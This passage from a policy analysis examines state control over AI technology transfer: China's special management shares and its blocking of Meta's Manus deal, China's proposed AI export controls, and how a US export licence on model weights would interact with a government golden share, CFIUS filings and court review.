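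Chinese officials call such holdings special management shares. China's 2017 rules on online news services provided for them. Their main purpose seems to be supervising what people read and watch, which is how investors and lawyers described the ByteDance stake to Oster and Osawa of The Information, a technology news site.

The subsidiary, now called Beijing Douyin Information Service, holds licenses for Douyin and the news app Toutiao. It is separate from ByteDance Ltd, through which the group runs TikTok globally, according to BusinessLIVE's *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board* (2021). So the government got no stake in TikTok, and Wu had no seat on the board of the company that would have to sell it.

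No public record shows that the stake influenced ByteDance's decision to keep the algorithm. If the subsidiary owned some of the code, Wu might have had a vote on licensing it, but there is no evidence of such a vote. The stake was meant for controlling domestic news, but it also gave the US government another reason to distrust the company. In August 2021 Senator Marco Rubio cited it when he urged President Biden to block TikTok.

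Commentators often describe these stakes as much more powerful. *The Socialist Temptation of Sam Altman*, an opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, says they give the Communist Party "special voting power and veto rights over corporate decisions." That may be true of some companies, but the terms of most Chinese stakes are not public, unlike U.S. Steel's list of reserved matters. Sayari (2026), a company that analyzes corporate records, looks for indirect signs, such as a small state holding or the sudden arrival of an officer with no known link to the company. These signs can reveal a state investor, but they do not show whether it can veto a technology transfer.

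### Manus

In March 2025 Butterfly Effect, a start-up with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. That summer the company moved to Singapore and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). In December Meta announced it was buying Manus for about $2 billion.

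On January 8, 2026, China's Commerce Ministry announced an assessment of Meta's deal with Manus, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. Authorities then restricted two of Manus's founders from leaving China, according to a Financial Times report cited in CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*.

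On April 27 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top planning agency, prohibited Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus and ordered the parties to withdraw from it. The commission did not name Meta, according to the Associated Press report in BNN Bloomberg, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). The law firm O'Melveny reports that the decision was a single sentence and gave no reasons. The firm infers that the legal basis was the Foreign Investment Security Review Measures, in force since 2021, because the office that issued the decision administers them.

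China's rules on foreign investment resemble CFIUS review in the United States. A foreign investor has to file before taking control of a Chinese business in a sensitive field such as key technologies or internet services. A minority stake counts as control if it gives the investor enough influence over the business. Officials have up to 105 working days to review a deal, or longer in special cases, and can order the parties to undo it.

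The legal difficulty was that the rules cover foreign investment in China, and Meta had bought a company based in Singapore. In *The Meta-Manus deal*, the Beijing lawyer Zhou (2026) thinks officials disregarded the company's move there because the technology, the founders and much of the data had come from China. The commission may have hinted at this by prohibiting the acquisition of the Manus "project" rather than of a particular company. But Manus had shut down its Chinese operations, so one could also argue that no Chinese business was left to review. The commission gave no reasons, so its answer to that argument is not publicly known.

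Zhou also infers that officials worried about export controls, the movement of data, and strengthening an American rival. These motives are plausible, but the commission has not confirmed any of them. Manus's most valuable technology was probably its method of coordinating several AI models. That method is easier to describe as an exported technology than as a sensitive industry, yet the commission did not publicly invoke the export catalogue. There is also no sign that the state held a special share in Manus.

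The parties spent months undoing the purchase. In June early investors, including the Chinese internet company Tencent, planned to buy Manus back for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). Manus was also considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. According to Inc. Russia's summary of a later Financial Times report, Tencent would be the largest minority owner and Manus would stay in Singapore. In August Manus announced that it would soon be independent again and would delete some of the data its users had generated under Meta's ownership.

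Beijing could reverse the change of ownership because it had influence over the founders. Meta also had reason to cooperate, since it received about $18 billion from Chinese advertisers in 2024. But CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, noted that Meta had described the two teams as already "deeply integrated." Meta's engineers had had four months to learn how Manus worked, and a government order could not remove that knowledge.

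### New rules on Chinese models

Besides Manus, officials investigated several other Chinese start-ups for possible export control violations, and in June Beijing tightened its rules on overseas deals involving Chinese investors, data and technology, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*. In July Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models, both open-weight and closed (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, 2026).

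The ministries published a milder proposal on October 16. It would add 23 AI technologies to the export catalogue, six of them to the prohibited part. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the restricted part would cover the core technology of any model that took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten for certain abilities at the time of export. Core technology includes source code, architecture and training methods as well as weights, so the draft goes further than the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered only weights.

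The draft also controls some models because of their training data. A model trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" and offered as a service could not leave the country, and one trained on less sensitive "important data" would usually need a license. These controls would apply even if the data itself stayed in China. According to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a model could avoid the control on important data if such data made up no more than 0.1 percent of its training data and the model met other conditions.

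If the example company were Chinese, its Model A would exceed the limit of 10^26 operations. The table shows what the draft would mean for the model, assuming it used no core or important data.

| What the company does | Under the October 2026 draft |
|---|---|
| Answers foreign users from servers in China | Outside the controls |
| Runs a copy in its own data center abroad | License needed, but approval may be automatic |
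| Gives a copy to its partner in the United Arab Emirates | License needed |
| Publishes the weights | License needed, but approval may be automatic |

The proposal would exempt weights that are already public, like those of Kimi K3. Unlike the American rule, it would require developers to ask for approval before releasing new weights. State media describe approval as immediate, but officials would hear of each release beforehand and could change the terms. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as Beijing showing that it can shut off the supply of open models, even though it isn't doing so now.

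Consultation ended on November 15, and the catalogue was still only a proposal on December 3, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) appeared. One part, a registration requirement, has been in force since October 16. Companies must register with the Commerce Ministry before they transfer a listed technology abroad or license it to a foreign user, and also when a foreign company is about to become the owner or controller of listed technology in China. Registration is not an approval, but it would give officials early notice of a sale like Manus's, as long as the technology had not already left China.

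State media linked the proposal to keeping start-ups in China. Global Times' *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management* complained that American funds had pressed Chinese start-ups to move abroad, and described an AI video company that closed its Shenzhen entity and moved its whole team to the United States.

DeepSeek and MiniMax registered for open releases and overseas licensing within a week. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, reports that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said AI companies could carry on "as usual."

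Developers may have become more cautious anyway. Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without its weights, and Tencent and Moonshot reduced their latest models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Ding and Anderson connect these steps to the October proposal in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. The timing fits, but the companies may have had other reasons. Z.ai was already reviewing the security of GLM-5.3 before its August release, two months before the draft, and a developer can earn more from a model that customers cannot download.

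### How much carries over to other countries

Some of what China did has close parallels in democracies. In 2020, Trump ordered ByteDance to give up TikTok's US business by undoing ByteDance's 2017 purchase of Musical.ly, a Shanghai company with many American users. Like the Manus order, this reversed a finished deal between companies based outside the country that intervened. South Korea keeps lists of important technologies and requires approval before companies export them or sell themselves to foreigners. Other states could copy China's rule that licensing a technology counts as exporting it, even if the owner keeps the intellectual property.

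The pressure on Manus's founders would be much harder to copy. An American official could not keep an entrepreneur in the country to influence a merger review without a legal basis that a court could examine. Chinese law also makes investment security decisions final, so Manus had no obvious way to challenge the decision against it, which gave no reasons. In the United States, courts mostly cannot review the president's decision to block a deal, but in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) a federal appeals court held that a Chinese-owned company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence against it and respond.

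China's experience is a poor guide to how useful a golden share would be elsewhere. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* lists many other ways Beijing can influence its AI companies, including party channels, data rules, model registration and the allocation of computing power. A government with all of these seldom needs a vote on a company's board, but one with fewer powers might rely on a share much more. So even though China isn't known to have vetoed a technology transfer this way, that doesn't show that such a veto would fail in California or Paris.

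The Cairo Review essay also warns that heavy control could drive away China's best researchers and slow its developers. The Manus case may make this worse. A founder who has watched Beijing undo the sale of a company that had already moved to Singapore could reasonably conclude that it is safer to start the next company abroad, before developing any technology in China that Beijing could control.

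## What happens when an export license and a share veto both apply

No government is known to have applied both instruments to the same transfer of an AI model. China has both, but for TikTok and Manus it publicly relied on export controls and investment review. The results below therefore come from legal texts, and they assume that the United States has brought back the 2025 control on closed weights, with its exceptions, and also holds a golden share in the example company.

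U.S. Steel's charter would leave most of the routes open, so this example assumes a stricter one. The example company needs the government's consent before it, or any company it controls, places weights abroad, publishes them or pays for a large training run abroad. It also needs consent to move its headquarters or merge into a foreign group. In the table, a route is "open" if neither BIS nor the holder of the share has to approve it, though other laws may still apply.

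| Route out of the country | Control only | Veto only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy Model A to the London subsidiary | No license needed under AIA, if storage is secure enough | Consent needed | Consent and secure storage needed |
| Give Model A to the hosting partner in the United Arab Emirates | License needed, denial presumed | Consent needed | License and consent needed |
| The partner passes Model A to an Abu Dhabi bank | License needed, denial presumed | Open, unless the hosting contract forbids it | License needed, denial presumed |
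| Another US developer gives the partner a similar model | License needed, denial presumed | Open | License needed, denial presumed |
| Publish Model B | Open | Consent needed | Consent needed |
| Train Model C in London | Open | Consent needed | Consent needed |
| Move the headquarters abroad, or merge with the foreign buyer | Open | Consent needed | Consent needed |
| Serve foreign users through an API | Open | Open | Open |
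| Researchers join a foreign rival | Open | Open | Open |
| A customer distills Model A | Open | Open | Open |

A license lifts BIS's prohibition on a transfer, and the government's consent as shareholder lifts the prohibition in the company's charter. Neither requires the company to export anything. If a transfer needs both, a single refusal stops it.

The company needs both permissions in only one row, the transfer to the Emirati partner, though it would also need both for London if the server room there failed the security conditions. In most of the other rows, one instrument blocks a route that the other leaves open. The share veto covers the company's own choices, while the export rule covers the partner and the competitor, who never agreed to the charter. Using both does not stop researchers from leaving or customers from distilling the model. BIS could cut off API access by letter,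 as it did in June 2026, but a restored version of the 2025 rule would not cut it off.

### When the two answers differ

BIS might license the transfer to the Emirati partner while the holder of the share refuses consent, which could easily happen if the two had different aims. BIS might be satisfied that the partner's data center is safe from Chinese spies, while the holder might want the company to serve Gulf customers from Virginia to keep the servers and jobs at home.

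The example company would then have to keep the file at home. If it sent the file anyway, it would break its charter but not export law, so BIS could not fine it and the government could turn only to the Delaware court. The stricter decision would therefore apply, but the penalties for violating it would be weaker than those under export law.

The company could also end up owing the partner money. Hosting contracts often make delivery conditional on an export license. If the contract did not mention the shareholder's consent, the partner could argue that the company had to deliver once it had the license. A careful lawyer would make delivery conditional on both the license and the consent.

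In the reverse case, the holder consents but BIS refuses the license. Sending the file would then be an export violation, punishable by heavy fines and possibly prison, and the consent would be no defense. Under the penalty provisions in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, it is also unlawful to "permit, or approve" a prohibited export. A cautious holder would therefore state that its consent takes effect only once BIS has issued any license the company needs. This would also help keep a company from mistaking the consent for an export license, which could happen if a Commerce official signs it, as one would for U.S. Steel.

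That conflict would probably not last long if the president personally wanted the transfer, because he could tell BIS to change its mind.

### Delays and contradictory conditions

The U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls* sets a goal that Commerce generally decide license applications within 30 days. Officials must tell applicants how their applications are progressing and, if they refuse one, why. No published account of the U.S. Steel share mentions a deadline for the holder's decisions or a duty to explain them.

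If BIS and the holder each took 30 days, the example company would wait one month if they worked at the same time and two if the holder started only after BIS finished. Open models trailed the best closed ones by very roughly six months in 2026, so a two-month wait could use up a third of the time in which Model A is better than what the partner could download for free. Whichever of them decides last also has the stronger bargaining position, because by then the company has already met the other's demands.

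The example company can meet most of BIS's and the holder's conditions at once. If BIS wants a yearly security audit and the holder wants one every quarter, quarterly audits satisfy both. The conditions conflict when one official requires what the other forbids. To prevent diversion, BIS might insist that the company's own engineers run the partner's servers, while the holder might forbid the company to move engineers to Abu Dhabi because it wants to protect American jobs. The company could then obey both only by not exporting.

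Once a copy is abroad, the company no longer has that option. Suppose the consent requires the partner to erase the weights and all its logs when the contract ends, but the EAR require the parties to an export to keep their records for five years. The company should keep the records, because destroying them would be an offense, and ask the holder to change the term. A charter could settle such cases in advance by giving license conditions priority.

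Under the U.S. Code, the Commerce Department can also suspend or revoke a license after granting it. That would keep the partner from receiving further models but would not recover any it already has.

### Who can challenge which decision

People usually challenge arbitrary agency decisions in federal court under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* exempts most export control decisions from that act. The example company could appeal a refused license within the Commerce Department under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appeals and Judicial Review*. It could also argue in court that BIS had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but a judge would not normally consider whether the refusal was reasonable.

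ACUS, the federal agency that advises the government on administrative procedure, studied a similar exemption in an older export law. In 1991 it called that exemption "unnecessary" and recommended repealing it, though it accepted that export control was a sensitive area where court review should burden the government as little as possible. Congress still included an exemption in the 2018 statute.

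A company that receives a letter like Anthropic's could also repeat Legion's argument that an emergency-powers law protects a model's answers. Lutnick relied partly on 50 U.S.C. 4817, and that section itself bars Commerce from using it against technology the emergency-powers law describes. A court could therefore consider the argument without first deciding whether the emergency-powers law limits the rest of export control.

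If the holder of the share refused consent, the Delaware court could decide whether the charter required consent, for example whether a heavily compressed version of Model A still counted as Protected Weights. It would be much less willing to rule that the holder should have consented. Delaware law generally lets holders of preferred stock use their vetoes in their own interest. But in *Basho Technologies v. Georgetown Basho* (2018), the Court of Chancery held an investor liable for using its blocking rights to cut a company off from other funding and push through its own deal. A government that used its veto to run the example company might resemble that investor, but it would probably claim sovereign immunity, the principle that nobody can sue the government without its permission.

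The company's rights might depend on who held the share. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the president is not an agency under the APA, so a president's refusal would be hard to challenge under that act. After Trump leaves office, the Treasury and Commerce Departments will hold the consent rights in U.S. Steel. If two departments held similar rights in an AI developer and refused consent, the developer could argue that they had acted as agencies, and that the export exemption did not apply because they had acted as a shareholder. The refusal might then be easier to challenge than a license denial. No court has ruled on this.

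The Deep Dive's *Trump Admin OKs US Steel Buyout With "Golden Share"* suggests that shareholders could sue directors for agreeing to a golden share. U.S. Steel no longer has outside shareholders who could sue, because Nippon Steel owns all of it, but an AI developer might have thousands. The article also mentions *Youngstown* (1952), in which the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of steel mills. That comparison is weak because U.S. Steel agreed to the share and a statute lets the president block or allow foreign purchases of U.S. companies.

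### How a weights control reaches foreign investors

Companies can usually choose whether to tell CFIUS about a foreign investment, but they must file in some cases involving "critical technologies." An export control on model weights would bring AI developers into that category.

Weights under ECCN 4E091 met the definition of critical technology in eCFR's *Critical technologies* because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controlled them for regional stability. Weights under a restored entry would meet it too, as long as BIS controlled them for the same reason. Model B would stop being critical technology once the company published it.

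Whether an investor must file a declaration depends on export law. Kelley Drye explains that the duty depended on the American company's industry until the Treasury Department replaced that test in 2020. Under eCFR's *Mandatory declarations*, the parties must now file at least 30 days before the deal closes if the American company would need a license to export its critical technology to the investor. The duty covers purchases of the whole company and smaller stakes that come with rights such as a board seat or access to confidential technical information.

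This test can require even buyers from allied countries to file. The 2025 entry required a license for every country, and the CFIUS test ignores most license exceptions, including AIA. A Japanese company buying the example company would have had to file, even though the example company could have sent it Model A without applying for a license. The regulation exempts some buyers, mainly "excepted investors," who must meet strict conditions and come from a few close allies such as Britain and Canada.

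The parties must also look at who owns the investor. If a British company that was not an excepted investor had a Chinese shareholder with 25 percent of its votes, the parties would have to ask whether an export to that shareholder needed a license. If the control list entry for model weights covered every country, the export would always need one.

CFIUS usually judges whether a technology is critical as of the date the parties sign a binding agreement. If BIS restored the export control entry a week after the foreign buyer signed, the buyer would not have to file. CFIUS could still review the purchase, because it can review any deal that gives a foreigner control of an American business.

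An is-informed letter is harder to classify. CFIUS's definition of critical technology also covers emerging and foundational technologies controlled under 50 U.S.C. 4817. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS considers technologies identified under section 4817 critical whether it calls them emerging or foundational. Lutnick's June letter cited that section, so on a literal reading Anthropic's two models were critical technology for eighteen days, and many foreign investors who signed a deal during that period would have had to file with CFIUS.

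But section 4817 covers only technology that the government has identified through a process with public comment, and Lutnick had skipped that step. An investor could argue that the letter had not validly controlled anything under that section. Lutnick's other ground, section 744.22, would not help the government here, because a control based on the end user does not put an item on the Commerce Control List. An investor might also not know about a secret letter, and would then depend on the developer to reveal that a filing was due.

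The government could not use both routes for the same weights, because Section 4817 excludes technology that is already critical for other reasons, including regional stability. A restored entry would prevent Commerce from relying on that section for the weights the entry covered, though it would make the CFIUS result much clearer. A temporary listing would also be enough to make the weights critical technology. Linklaters' *“Emerging and Foundational Technologies” Update* gives the example of software for analyzing satellite images, which BIS placed in its temporary category for regional stability and which counted as critical technology.

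An export control on model weights could lead to a golden share. The control requires a foreign investor to file with CFIUS, which reviews the deal and can demand a golden share as a condition of approval. The U.S. Steel deal shows how strong that demand can be. The White House's *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel* allows the purchase only if the companies sign the security agreement and "remain in compliance thereafter," so Nippon Steel could lose its ownership after a serious breach.

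### One department, two permissions

In his November 2025 letter, Trump gave both government roles at U.S. Steel to Commerce officials. William Kimmitt, who decides on consent, is the under secretary for international trade and leads the part of the department that promotes American exports. David Shapiro, the government's director, is chief counsel of the Investment Accelerator, an office that helps large investors. Both keep their roles while they work for the government, unless Trump directs otherwise. BIS has a different under secretary, so different people would decide on the license and the consent, but all three officials report to the commerce secretary.

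If the same arrangement applied to the example company, the secretary could use the share veto to get around Congress's ban on Commerce charging for export licenses. Under the ban, "No fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of an application, but it does not mention shareholder consents. The secretary could therefore ask for a payment, or for a new data center in a politically useful state, in return for shareholder consent to send Model A to Abu Dhabi.

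In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licenses, which critics argued violated the ban on license fees. A golden share would let the government make similar deals with less legal risk. The company might gladly accept, since paying would cost it less than a refusal.

Another problem is that the government's director would read the example company's plans before the company applied for a license, and might learn things that an applicant would normally keep to itself. The problem grows if the government holds shares in several developers. The American Action Forum points out that antitrust law bars one person from serving as a director of two competitors, and that different government directors would still represent the same owner. A golden share pays nothing, which removes the temptation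 to favor a profitable company, but Commerce could still learn the export plans of every rival it licenses.

The best argument for having the Commerce Department handle both the license and the veto is that the same staff could set one deadline and avoid contradictory conditions. But export licensing also involves the State, Defense and Energy Departments, so Commerce cannot always decide alone.

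A charter could reduce the conflict by keeping licensing officials from exercising the share's powers. According to S&P Global, U.S. Steel's charter already bars anyone affiliated with Ancora, an investment firm that had tried to replace the company's management, from acting for the president. An AI developer's charter could bar anyone who supervises export licensing from acting for the share's holder, and could forbid the holder to take anything of value for its consent. These rules would help with ordinary officials but do little to restrain a president. Stephen Heifetz, a former CFIUS official, told S&P Global that direct presidential involvement might not matter much in practice, since "the CFIUS agencies ultimately report to the president."

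### Complements or duplicates

The table suggests that the two instruments complement each other. To keep its developers at home, a government needs a say over mergers, headquarters and foreign training runs, which a share veto gives it and an export rule does not. It also needs the export rule to bind foreign partners and other American developers. If officials make a mistake with one instrument, they may catch it when applying the other.

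An export license and a share veto overlap when the example company itself sends weights to a foreign partner, and the case for requiring both is weaker there. A second check adds more protection the more independently the two officials decide. If each official wrongly approved one dangerous transfer in ten and their mistakes were unrelated, only one in a hundred would get past both. If the same secretary guided both officials, the rate could stay close to one in ten, and the company would do twice the paperwork for little added protection.

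Critics could add that existing law already gives the government much of the power that a share would. Before licensing an export, Commerce must consider whether it would significantly harm the American defense industry, for instance by eliminating the jobs of people with essential skills, and must refuse the license if it would. This amounts to a test of whether capability stays at home, though exporting a copy of a file would rarely fail it, since the original stays in the country. CFIUS agreements often require a company to keep operations in the United States or accept an approved director. David Plotinsky, the former Justice Department official, told S&P Global that the U.S. Steel share was "not that different from what CFIUS often does."

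The government could avoid most of the duplication by writing the charter so that the company needs no consent for a transfer while BIS requires a license for it and is enforcing the requirement. If BIS dropped the rule or stopped enforcing it, the veto would apply again. The enforcement condition matters because Commerce stopped enforcing the 2025 rule in May 2025 but did not repeal it until November 2026. If the government also objected to the London copy, it would still have to require consent for transfers under AIA.

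### Which one lasts longer

The administration can quickly impose or drop an export control whenever it wants, because BIS does not have to invite public comment before it changes a rule. The exemption that keeps most export decisions out of court also frees BIS from the APA's rulemaking procedures. A statute would last longer, but Congress has never passed one on model weights.

The company cannot remove a golden share without the holder's consent, but the holder can waive the veto with a signature. BIS publishes a notice when it repeals a rule, but no published term of the U.S. Steel share requires the government to announce a consent, and a private company has little reason to announce one. If the holder allowed the example company to send Model A to Abu Dhabi without announcing it, the public might learn of it years later or not at all.

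Bankruptcy could also end the share's protection. A court could let the example company sell Model A to another American developer, whose charter would give the government no veto. The export rule would still cover the file after the sale.

Having both a license requirement and a share veto protects less against a change of policy than it might seem to, because the same president controls both. An administration that stopped enforcing the license requirement would probably also consent freely where the share gave it a veto. A later president could restore the requirement by letter within hours and would still have the share, but any weights that had left in the meantime would stay abroad.

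A company's charter could at least require the government to publish each consent 30 days before it takes effect, which would give Congress time to object. The government could publish these in the Federal Register, as Trump did with his letter naming Kimmitt and Shapiro.
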